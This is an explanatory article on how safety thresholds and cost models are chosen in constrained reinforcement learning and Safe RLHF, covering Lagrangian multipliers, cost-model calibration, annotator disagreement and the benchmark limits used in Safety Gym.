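# How Safety Thresholds Are Set in Constrained AI Alignment

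## What a safety constraint is and how its threshold works

A safety constraint in AI training is a requirement that measured harm stay at or below a set number while training makes the system as useful as possible. This number is the threshold, d, which researchers also call a safety budget. The idea comes from operations research and robotics, where the harm might be a collision or wear on a joint. Since 2023, researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the harm is a dangerous or abusive answer.

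Usefulness and safety conflict in such systems. A chatbot that refuses every request will never help anyone make a weapon, but it will also be useless. With a safety constraint, training makes the system as useful as possible while keeping harm under a limit. Once harm is below that limit, training doesn't reward reducing it further.

### The problem in symbols

The standard model of an agent that learns by trial and error is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, R(π), usually with a discount so that later rewards count for less.

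A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at each step, the cost, which scores harm separately from reward. If C(π) is the expected total cost of a policy, the problem is:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The goal is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a threshold d. A designer can add further costs, each with its own threshold. The formulation is old, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from it.

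Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, carried the problem over to language models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and the model then trains to score well with that network. Dai and colleagues trained two such networks, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The prompt x takes the place of the state, the whole response y takes the place of the action, and the problem becomes:

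maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over prompts from some fixed collection and over the responses the model gives to them. (The Safe RLHF paper uses the opposite sign convention and writes the threshold as −d.) Later papers have kept this form. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes d as "a predefined safety threshold", and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) adds one term, a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

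Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. They settled for a limit on expected cost, which is weaker but more tractable, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee anything about all possible responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same change for much the same reason.

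How closely a limit on average cost matches a promise of safety depends on whether costs can be negative. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) defines a CMDP whose costs are never negative. With a threshold of 0, the agent must never do anything that carries a cost, because nothing could bring the average back down. The paper calls this a hard constraint, and any threshold above 0 a soft one. If a cost model gives harmless answers negative scores, a threshold of 0 is no longer hard, because harmless answers can offset harmful ones in the average.

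### Constraints and penalties

A simpler way to discourage harm is to pick a fixed weight w and train the system to maximise reward minus w times cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) makes the best-known case against this method. The OpenAI paper introduced Safety Gym, in which simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards.

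Ray and colleagues criticised fixed penalties for two reasons. First, a designer usually knows the level of safety they want but can't work out before training which penalty weight will produce it. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a weight that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't keep the agent safe during training, which matters for a robot that learns in the real world.

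They also argued that safety suits being treated as a constraint because safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the harm measure further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The threshold is meant to be set at that point, but they said little about how to find it. They describe the threshold as "a human-selected hyperparameter", a setting that training does not learn, and the Safety Gym software measures harm but leaves the human designer to choose the threshold.

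Later work supports the complaint about weights. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. A constrained method with its step size taken from the same 20 values hit the target 15 times, with 84% accuracy compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer grid might well have found a good weight, but each point on a grid requires a full training run. Weights also don't carry over from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same rule in five simulated environments, choosing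 the largest tested weight up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of its unpenalised return. That weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits improve accountability. Outsiders can check whether the finished model meets a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes the limit visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

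This argument is most convincing when the cost has a plain unit. In the Safety Gym experiments, the cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps means 25 bad steps on average, and anyone can judge whether that is too many. A learned harm score has no such unit. A designer who wants at most one harmful answer in a thousand doesn't know which threshold d would achieve that, just as they wouldn't know which penalty weight w would. Ramirez and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say a penalty may be the better choice for "proxy quantities for which no clear threshold is available", which seems to describe a cost model's output.

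A broader version of this objection is that constraints only move the alignment problem, because someone still has to specify the cost. Ray and colleagues replied that cost functions can come from human data as readily as rewards can, and that a rule such as not striking people should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. That is a fair defence of keeping cost separate from reward, but it does not help anyone choose the threshold.

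### How the multiplier enforces the threshold

Training algorithms for neural networks are good at maximising one quantity and bad at obeying side conditions. The Lagrangian method, the usual way round this, turns the constrained problem into a penalised one whose weight adjusts itself. It works with the expression:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The weight λ, which cannot be negative, is the multiplier. The policy changes so as to raise L, and the multiplier changes so as to lower it. In practice the two alternate. After each improvement of the policy, the algorithm estimates the current expected cost and updates the multiplier by:

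λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. If the policy costs more than d, the bracket is positive and λ rises, so that harm weighs more in the next round. If the policy costs less than d, λ falls and the policy has more freedom to pursue reward. While λ stands still, the term λd is a constant and has no effect on which policy is best. The threshold acts on the policy only by way of the multiplier.

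*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the scheme to a thermostat-like controller with d as the setpoint. Control engineers call the update above integral control. The multiplier responds late and then overshoots because it adds up past violations. In one of the paper's runs, with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training. Adding terms for the violation's current size and rate of change damped the oscillations. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a high starting value for the multiplier makes early exploration safer but can keep the agent from completing its task, while a high learning rate makes the multiplier oscillate.

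The method reduces costs, but it also reduces reward. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, Ray and colleagues found that a standard algorithm with a multiplier ended with 2.6% of the excess cost and 24% of the reward of the same algorithm without one. Dai and colleagues updated the multiplier based on a moving average of the cost model's scores. They applied the updates to its logarithm, which keeps the multiplier positive.

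At the solution, the multiplier is the reward gained by loosening the threshold by one unit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a high value means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce cost.

### A prompt with three possible answers

Suppose that a model faces a single risky prompt and has three answers available.

| Answer | Reward | Cost |
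|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −4 |
| Safe partial help | 2 | −1 |
| Harmful compliance | 3 | +5 |

A policy is a set of three probabilities, one for each answer. Without a constraint, the best policy always complies, which gives a reward of 3.

When d = 0, always giving partial help has an average cost of −1, one unit below the threshold. Shifting probability p from partial help to harmful compliance raises the average cost by 6p and the average reward by p, so the policy can shift at most p = 1/6. It then complies harmfully one time in six and gives partial help the other five, for an average reward of 2 + 1/6, or about 2.17. It could also offset harmful answers with refusals, but the reward would be lower. Complying harmfully four times in nine and refusing otherwise also has an average cost of 0, but an average reward of only 1.33.

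At d = −1, the best policy always gives partial help, which exactly meets the cost limit. At d = −3, always giving partial help exceeds the limit, so the policy must refuse two times in three. Each refusal lowers the cost by 3 and the reward by 2 compared with partial help.

| Threshold d | Best policy | Expected reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | always complies | 3 | 0 (for d above 5) |
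| 0 | complies 1/6, partial help 5/6 | 2.17 | 1/6 |
| −1 | always partial help | 2 | anywhere from 1/6 to 2/3 |
| −3 | refuses 2/3, partial help 1/3 | 0.67 | 2/3 |
| below −4 | none exists | – | grows without limit |

The multiplier is 1/6 for every d between −1 and 5, because raising d by one unit there lets a sixth of the answers change from partial help to harmful. Between −4 and −1 it is 2/3, because the same increase lets a third of the answers change from refusals to partial help, and each change adds two points of reward. The effect of tightening by one unit therefore depends on where it starts. Tightening from 0 to −1 removes all the harmful answers and lowers reward by a sixth of a point. Tightening further, to −2, lowers reward by four times as much, with no harmful answers left to remove.

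Dai and colleagues started from the condition that every response have a cost of at most 0. Here, that condition would also have ruled out harmful compliance and left partial help as the best answer. Applying the same threshold to the average cost allows harmful compliance one time in six, which raises the average reward by 1/6. The average also doesn't depend on how the harmful responses are distributed across prompts. Over a large set of prompts like this one, a model that always complies on one prompt in six has the same expected reward and cost as a model that complies one time in six on each prompt.

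With a fixed penalty weight w, refusal scores 4w, partial help scores 2 + w, and compliance scores 3 − 5w. Compliance scores highest when w is below 1/6, partial help when w is between 1/6 and 2/3, and refusal when w is above 2/3. No weight makes the mixture that is best at d = 0 the only top scorer. At w = 1/6, compliance and partial help tie, and every mixture of the two scores the same.

An adaptive multiplier handles the tie by alternating between the two answers. Suppose λ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.01 and d = 0, and the policy switches fully to whichever answer scores best. Compliance has a cost of 5, so λ rises by 0.05 a round and reaches 0.20 after four rounds. Partial help, with a cost of −1, now scores best, and λ falls by 0.01 a round to 0.16, where compliance scores best again. The policy then repeats a cycle of one round of harmful compliance and five of partial help.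 Averaged over a cycle, this matches the best policy exactly, but the model doesn't follow that policy in any single round. If training stops in a compliance round, the resulting model complies every time.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this can happen in general. Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weighting of its rewards produces the right policy. The adaptive method meets the requirement only on average over time, so stopping it at some iteration doesn't guarantee a near-optimal policy. The problem is less severe in language-model training because the penalty for drifting from the reference copy keeps every answer's probability above zero and makes the probabilities change smoothly with λ. A single fixed multiplier can therefore meet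 the threshold exactly.

In the main experiment supporting adaptive multipliers for language models, Dai and colleagues compared their method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above favoured one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive method. Yet *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a broad class of policies, constrained and penalised problems have the same set of best trade-offs. If that holds even roughly for a language model, the adaptive method's advantage came from the wide gaps between the tested weights or from the course of training. Some untested weight between 0.5 and 5 might have matched it, though the constraint would still have the benefit of stating a target level.

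### The five choices inside a constraint

The constraint "expected cost at most 0" involves five decisions, and in the three-answer example, changing any one of them changes what the model may do.

- The harm score. If the cost model doubles all its scores, d = 0 still allows one harmful answer in six, but d = −1, which used to allow none, now allows one in twelve.
- The dataset. Add one innocuous prompt, with an answer that costs −4, for every risky one. The average over both can then stay at 0 while the model complies with the risky prompt five times in six.
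- The statistic. The average is one option. A cap on the share of harmful answers, say one in a hundred, would hold however much credit the refusals earned.
- The reference point. Zero can mean the cost model's own border between harmless and harmful, or it can mean "no worse than before". If an earlier version of the model complied half the time, a limit of no added harm lets the new one do the same.
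- The number. With everything else in place, moving d from 0 to −1 to −3 takes the model from occasional harm to steady partial help to refusing most of the time.

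## How a cost model sets the scale of harm

A threshold of −3 has no meaning until someone defines what a score of −3 represents. In Safe RLHF, the scores come from the cost model. The people who train it determine where zero lies and how much harm one unit represents, partly through the labels they collect and partly through the loss, the formula that training minimises.

### From 14 categories to one number

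Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same risky question. They sampled three to six responses per prompt and paid about 70 crowdworkers to annotate them in two stages, using a scheme that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed for the *BeaverTails* dataset.

In the first stage, a worker checks the prompt and the response together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm, terrorism, adult content and "controversial topics, politics". The response is labeled safe if the exchange poses no risk in any category, and harmful otherwise. The cost model therefore trains on the same harmful label for a coarse insult as for instructions for making a bomb.

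In the second stage, workers rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness. Ji and colleagues also required every harmless response to rank above every harmful one. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train the cost model.

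Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the workers agree with each other more often. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

### Why ranking alone leaves zero free

The usual way to turn rankings into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. If C(A) and C(B) are the costs of two responses to the same prompt, the model sets

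P(A is judged more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores appears in the formula. Adding 100 to both changes no prediction, so no amount of ranking data can rule the addition out. In the terms of *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the model is identifiable only up to an additive constant. With language models the freedom is greater still, because workers only compare responses to the same prompt, and the constant can therefore differ from prompt to prompt.

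Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change which response is best, so the constant does not matter when a reward model is used to choose between them. It does matter for a constraint, which compares the score with a fixed number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, warns against reading the raw score of a comparison-trained model as an absolute measure.

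To test what happens without a fixed zero, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the first round's harmlessness rankings alone. It predicted 69.5% of rankings correctly but only 55.4% of safety labels, little better than chance. The scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so heavily that no cut-off could separate them.

Their remedy was to add the labels to the loss. Let s be +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. For a pair in which A is the more harmful, the loss is:

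−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A · C(A)) − log σ(s_B · C(B))

The first term is the ranking loss. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Dai and colleagues explain these two terms by imagining a response exactly on the border of harm, with a cost of 0. Each safety label then works like an extra comparison between the real response and the imaginary one, so σ(C) is the probability that annotators judge a response harmful.

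Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds, using responses from the latest version of the chatbot. In the first round, the labels also raised ranking accuracy from 69.5% to 74.5%.

| Round | Ranking accuracy | Safety label accuracy | Share of safe labels in the collected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% | 49% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% | 89% |

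The last column, calculated from the paper's counts of safe and unsafe pairs, affects how to interpret the accuracy figures. In the first round, about half the labels were safe, so 95.6% accuracy is a strong result. By the third round, the chatbot rarely gave unsafe responses. If the test data had the same mix as the collected pairs, a rule that labeled every response safe would have been right 89% of the time, more often than the cost model.

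The 66.53% agreement on safety probably refers to rankings rather than labels, though Dai and colleagues don't say which. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues found 81.68% agreement on labels but only 60.91% on harmlessness rankings. The cost model's accuracy also suggests that the figure refers to rankings. If two independent annotators agree 66.53% of the time, even a perfect model of the annotators can match one person's judgement only about 79% of the time. The cost model's ranking accuracy is below that ceiling in every round, but its label accuracy is above it.

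### What a score of −3 means

Dai and colleagues used −3 as the threshold in their second and third rounds. Under the model's formula, a response that scores −3 has a probability of σ(−3), or 4.7%, of being judged harmful. The probability is 50% at a score of 0 and 98% at +4.

The constraint applies to the average score, though, and an average score does not convert to an average probability of harm in the same way. Suppose half of a model's responses score −10 and the other half score +4, for an average of −3. The first half are almost certainly harmless and the second half are almost certainly harmful, so the average probability of harm is about 49%. As long as no response scores above 18, the average probability for an average score of −3 is lowest, at 4.7%, when every response scores −3, and any spread in the scores raises it.

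The probabilities may also be inaccurate. Dai and colleagues report how often the cost model's score has the correct sign, but not whether annotators call about 5% of responses scored near −3 harmful, which a calibration check would show. There is reason to expect a mismatch because the ranking term acts on the same scores as the labels. When only one response in a pair is harmful, the ranking term pushes the two scores further apart than the labels alone would, so the scores can overstate how certain the verdict is.

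The score also doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. Moving from +4 to +8 raises the probability of a harmful label only from 98.2% to 99.97%, so differences between scores above +4 come mostly from the rankings. Those rankings only compare responses to the same prompt, so they include no comparison between, say, a racist joke and a recipe for nerve gas.

Retraining can change the scale even when people's judgements stay the same. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues added a regularisation term to the loss, a penalty of 0.01 times the squared score, which pulls all scores towards zero. Its effect is easiest to see with the ranking term left out. Let p be the probability that an annotator labels a given response harmful. Without the penalty, the best score satisfies σ(C) = p, so a score of −3 means that p is 4.7%. With the penalty, it satisfies

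σ(C) + 0.01 · C = p

and a score of −3 means that p is 1.7%. The same threshold has become nearly three times as strict. In real training the ranking term and the new data move the scale as well, possibly in the other direction, so anyone who carries a threshold over to a retrained cost model has to measure again what it stands for.

### Scores that are probabilities

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the rankings with safe or unsafe labels. Its cost model is a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned as a classifier on 2,500 labeled prompt–response pairs, and its output ranges from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

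The paper's theoretical argument against the older design is that a harmless response can end up with a positive cost simply because workers keep ranking it below even milder ones. In its worked example, two responses are both labelled safe, and the milder one scores −0.9. With about five responses per prompt, the less mild one rises to +0.1. But the example counts each response's safety label only once, whereas the Safe RLHF loss counts it in every pair that includes the response. Counted that way, the less mild response settles at −0.45, on the safe side of zero, however many pairs there are.

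The experimental evidence is harder to dismiss. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the paper found that the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but labelled only 44 of the 466 safe ones as safe. Its accuracy was therefore 58%, compared with the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues reported. The new classifier, trained on the same data for this comparison, got 97% right. The paper attributes the older model's errors to keyword sensitivity, citing a refusal that the model rated as unsafe because it called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Keywords may explain some of the errors, but a misplaced zero would also produce this pattern, whether the fault lay in the cost model or in how the comparison read its scores.

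The new design's main advantage for setting a threshold is that the average is easy to interpret. If the probabilities are accurate, an average cost of 0.05 means 5% of responses are harmful. Scores never go below 0, so a very safe response can't cancel out a harmful one. The half-and-half mixture that averaged −3 on the old scale would average 0.49 on the new one.

The paper makes little use of this. It lists thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, which can't be met because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. If the minus signs come from Safe RLHF's reversed convention, the real thresholds are 0.4 and 0.5, and the second would allow half of all responses to be harmful. The paper reports accuracy, as Dai and colleagues did, but not calibration. It acknowledges that a safe/unsafe label leaves out severity.

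It is unclear whether a plain classifier also trains a better chatbot. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's raw outputs as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined loss. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replacing only the cost model raised the share of safe responses from 64.0% to 75.3%. The two classifiers differ in their training data and output range, and neither paper separates the effects of these differences.

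### Scores from written rubrics

Other researchers skip the trained cost model and ask a general-purpose language model to grade responses. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) has OpenAI's GPT-4o score each response from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (maximally harmful) and uses such scores directly as weights in training. The scores have the same range as the classifier's probabilities, but they measure how harmful a response is rather than how likely it is to be harmful. An average of 0.05 could mean that one response in twenty is maximally harmful and the rest are completely safe, or that every response is slightly harmful.

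A detailed rubric at least puts the border of harm in writing. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) have one AI agent attack a response and another defend it, both citing a written policy. A judge model then gives 1 to 3 points for breaches of the policy and 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe. A company can change this border by swapping the policy document, without retraining anything. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses one seven-point scale for how likely harm is for a particular user and another for how severe it would be. Most harm scores combine the two.

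A model may not apply a written scale of harm as people would. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compared an AI judge with three experts in chemical and biological safety on 50 responses. The judge ranked the responses in broadly the same order as the experts (a rank correlation of 0.63) but scored them 18.4 points higher on a scale with a maximum of 100. The gap shrank as the content became more harmful, so subtracting a constant would not have corrected it. *FUSE* therefore relies only on comparisons between models, not on absolute scores. A safety threshold cannot do the same because it applies to an absolute score.

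Small judge models can even rank the models they score in the wrong order. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) used three small judges with a danger scale from 0 to 3. The judges flagged between 32% and 55% of responses as dangerous, while human annotators flagged 15%. The two smallest judges also ranked the tested models differently from the annotators. Under a 20% limit on dangerous responses, this set would have passed using the annotators' labels but failed using those of any of the three judges.

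Giving the judge human-scored examples seems to help. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) used examples that five people had scored and explained, and its judge's harm ratings agreed strongly with human ratings on held-out items. The whole calibration set had only 36 items, too few to show how the judge treats rare kinds of harm. Researchers also have to choose the severity score at which behaviour counts as harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests AI counsellors, sets it at 2 on a five-point scale. Its judge matched two experts' verdicts 78% to 87% of the time, but agreement was only fair after correcting for chance.

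### Who decides where harm begins

In Safe RLHF, the zero point of the cost model mostly reflects the judgement of a few researchers, applied by annotators they selected for agreeing with them. About 200 people applied for the annotation work, and the 70 who stayed had matched the research team's answer key at least 90% of the time. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sample. Dai and colleagues didn't ask for full agreement, partly because of the expense and partly because it might have added the team's own biases.

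Other teams define unsafe content differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* labels any information that could help a wrongdoer as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. When a user asked how citizens in a dystopian novel might smuggle information past surveillance, an answer suggesting secret codes and hidden messages in art got an unsafe label and a score of 0.994. Suleymanov and colleagues compared ready-made safety classifiers with 180 labels from BeaverTails. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 agreed with 50% of the labels, and WildGuard agreed with 80%. A developer who switches between these classifiers changes what the constraint forbids, even if the threshold stays the same.

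Individual labellers disagree about harm as much as teams do. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same exchanges, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that members of a targeted group and outsiders gave significantly different toxicity ratings to the same content.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreement to three causes. Some annotators misunderstand the task. In a set of 350 conversations rated by 123 people, some raters marked a response unsafe because the user had said something vile, although the instructions were to judge only the chatbot. Sometimes the policy is vague, for instance about whether changing the subject is an adequate reply to a harmful remark. And some people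 hold different values. Better instructions can fix the first problem and a clearer policy can fix the second, but for the third someone has to choose whose view counts.

Annotators' labels are usually combined by majority vote, which gives a 51–49 split the same label as a unanimous verdict. This also discards minority judgements. Oesterling and colleagues found that most of the demographic groups they studied considered some responses unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe. Training on every annotator's label preserves the split but not the reason for it. A response gets a score near 0 whether half the annotators find it harmful and half find it harmless, or every annotator is unsure.

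Data from *DisaBench*, a study of harm to disabled people by Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) of Microsoft, can be used to calculate how much the harm rate depends on the rule for settling disputes between annotators. Four annotators with experience of disability ranked the categories of harm almost identically but differed over how severe they were. Two of the four then labelled each of 525 chatbot responses, and they disagreed on 143. A fifth rater settled the disputes, which put the harm rate at 23.6%. The rate would have been 12.8% if a response had counted as harmful only when both annotators said so, and 40% if one annotator had been enough.

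## The thresholds researchers use and the reasons they give

Researchers who publish a safety threshold rarely explain the number. The table below covers simulated robots and chatbots, and includes two opposite views of what a limit is for. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) allows no violations, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) allows more violations on harder tasks.

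| Work | Setting | Threshold | Reason given | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Safety Gym, 18 environments | 25 | none stated | unexplained |
| *Safety-Gymnasium* | robot navigation and running | 25 | none in the main text | inherited default |
| Wagner and colleagues | Safety-Gymnasium tasks | 0 | no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable | principle |
| Li and colleagues | running; Goal, Push and Button | 5; 20, 35 and 40 | limits that scale with difficulty keep the evaluation informative | fitted to task difficulty |
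| Dai and colleagues, round 1 | chatbot | 0 | border between safe and harmful labels | label boundary |
| Dai and colleagues, rounds 2 and 3 | chatbot | −3 | none stated | unknown, perhaps tuned |
| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* | chatbot | 0 | "for simplicity" | convenience |

The numbers in the column are not comparable with each other. The 25 is a number of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, while the −3 is a score from a cost model.

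### How 25 became the default

The limit of 25 goes back at least to Ray and colleagues, who used it in all their constrained experiments in 2019 without giving a reason. It lets a robot do something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps. They open the same paper by saying that robots working with people should never injure them during training. This is compatible with their limit of 25, because they used it only for their own comparisons and left the threshold for a real system to whoever designs it.

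*Safety-Gymnasium*, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym, kept the limit of 25 for comparing algorithms and extended it to running tasks, where an agent violates the constraint by going too fast rather than by hitting something. By 2025, Wagner and colleagues were citing 25 as the typical example of a positive limit.

A limit of 25 requires a much larger cost reduction for some robots than for others. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports each cost as a multiple of the limit, so the required reductions can be calculated. Without a constraint, the cost per episode was about 33 for a four-legged robot pushing a box, about 402 for a wheeled robot pressing buttons, and about 960 for a humanoid runner. Meeting the limit therefore required cuts of 24%, 94% and 97%, respectively.

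The size of the cut doesn't predict how much reward the robot loses. Seven of the eight constrained algorithms met the limit on the humanoid task, and they kept between 64% and 73% of the unconstrained reward. Only two met it on the button task, where one kept 1% of the reward and the other ended with a negative reward. The humanoid can meet the limit by slowing down and still make progress, but a robot that has to reach buttons among moving obstacles has no similarly easy way to meet it.

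Ray and colleagues' own results show a similar pattern. With the same limit of 25 in every environment, one of their Lagrangian algorithms kept 51% of an unconstrained baseline's reward in the nine environments with fewer hazards, but only 15% in the nine with more.

### The case for a shared limit

An arbitrary limit can be perfectly good for a benchmark, because the purpose of a benchmark is to compare algorithms. If one algorithm is tested with a limit of 25 and another with a limit of 50, the second may earn more reward only because it was allowed to do more harm. Using the same limit for every algorithm rules out this explanation. It also stops researchers from reporting results only at the limit where their own method looks best.

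Ray and colleagues based their comparison rules on this idea. An agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that meets it. If two agents meet the limit and have trained for the same length of time, one ranks above the other if it does better on either reward or average cost during training and no worse on the other measure. Under these rules, the limit only has to be low enough that an unconstrained agent breaks it and high enough that a useful agent can meet it, so 25 does not have to be an acceptable amount of harm.

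The resulting ranking still applies only to the chosen limit. On one navigation task in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the TRPO-Lagrangian algorithm earned 72% of the unconstrained reward at a cost of about 23, while CPO earned 78% at a cost of about 27.5. Only TRPO-Lagrangian meets a limit of 25. Both of these policies would meet a limit of 28, and CPO's would have the higher reward. But the algorithms would also have trained differently under a limit of 28, so it's impossible to tell from the published figures which would have ranked higher. Repeating the comparison at two or three limits would answer that question and still be fair to every algorithm.

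### Limits fitted to the task

Li and colleagues needed tasks with known limits to test a method that infers limits from human preferences. They set the limit at 5 for three running robots and at 20, 35 and 40 for Goal, Push and Button, three navigation tasks of increasing difficulty. In Goal, the robot drives to a target. In Push, it moves a box to the target, and in Button, it presses the right button while avoiding moving objects.

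Their reason is that researchers learn little from a single limit, because a loose one doesn't constrain the easy tasks and a tight one makes the hard tasks impossible. To support this, they reran all six tasks with a limit of 20. The table shows the returns (total rewards) of the algorithm that trained on the true costs.

| Task | Fitted limit | Return at fitted limit | Return at limit of 20 | Change |
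|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | +7% |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | +1% |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | +6% |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 | none |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | −62% |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | −71% |

This is the clearest evidence in these papers of what changing a threshold does. Quadrupling the limit for the running robots raised their return very little. Walker2d's gain of 18 is much smaller than the spread of 142 between runs at the fitted limit. In Push and Button, by contrast, a limit of 20 removed most of the return.

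Li and colleagues go further and say that returns in Push and Button fell to near zero and that the methods became indistinguishable. Their figures don't quite support this. The algorithm in the table kept 38% of its return in Push and 29% in Button, and the methods still differed on safety under the limit. Their own method had costs of about 21 in Push and 19 in Button, while a rival based on Safe RLHF had costs of 28 and 26. A benchmark is still informative if it shows one method exceeding the limit by 41% and another by 3%.

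Setting limits according to a task's difficulty makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it is a poor way to decide how much harm to allow. Each collision adds 1 to the cost in all three navigation tasks, so the Button robot is allowed to collide twice as often as the Goal robot only because collisions are harder to avoid in its task. Someone deciding whether to use the robot could just as reasonably conclude that it isn't ready for the Button task.

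### Three meanings of zero

A threshold of 0 still needs justification, because these papers use it for different reasons. It can mean that no harm is acceptable, mark the border between two labels, or simplify the algebra.

Wagner and colleagues set the threshold to 0 on principle. They accept positive limits for things like battery use and wear, which a robot can tolerate up to a point, but argue that no positive limit is acceptable where any cost means a catastrophe, such as hitting a person. They also object that a positive threshold confuses the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. Since their costs are never negative, a threshold of 0 is a hard constraint.

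The strength of this argument depends on which events count as a cost. In Safety Gym, a robot can incur a cost by hitting an obstacle or by driving over a marked circle on the floor, and setting the limit to 0 means treating both as catastrophes.

Setting the threshold to 0 still leaves researchers with choices. Wagner and colleagues' algorithm has a setting called the safety bias, a fraction between 0 and 1. Each update must achieve at least that fraction of the largest cost reduction available at that point, which leaves some room to improve reward. They prove that an idealised version reaches the lowest achievable cost in any problem with finitely many states and actions. If no policy avoids all harm, that lowest cost is above 0. The practical version approximates each step and has weaker guarantees of local improvement, so the chosen fraction may still affect the finished policy.

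Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a summed budget suits fuel or total exposure, but not a limit that applies at every step, such as the torque on a joint. In their method, each violation lowers the probability that the agent will keep collecting reward, and the designer sets a minimum for this "survival" probability.

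That replaces one unexplained number with two. For costs that follow a particular exponential pattern, Milosevic and colleagues show that a limit of d on discounted cost is equivalent to a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + λd), where λ sets how strongly each violation counts (it is not the multiplier). The same limit of 25 therefore means a survival probability of at least 50% if λ is 0.04 and at least 91% if λ is 0.004.

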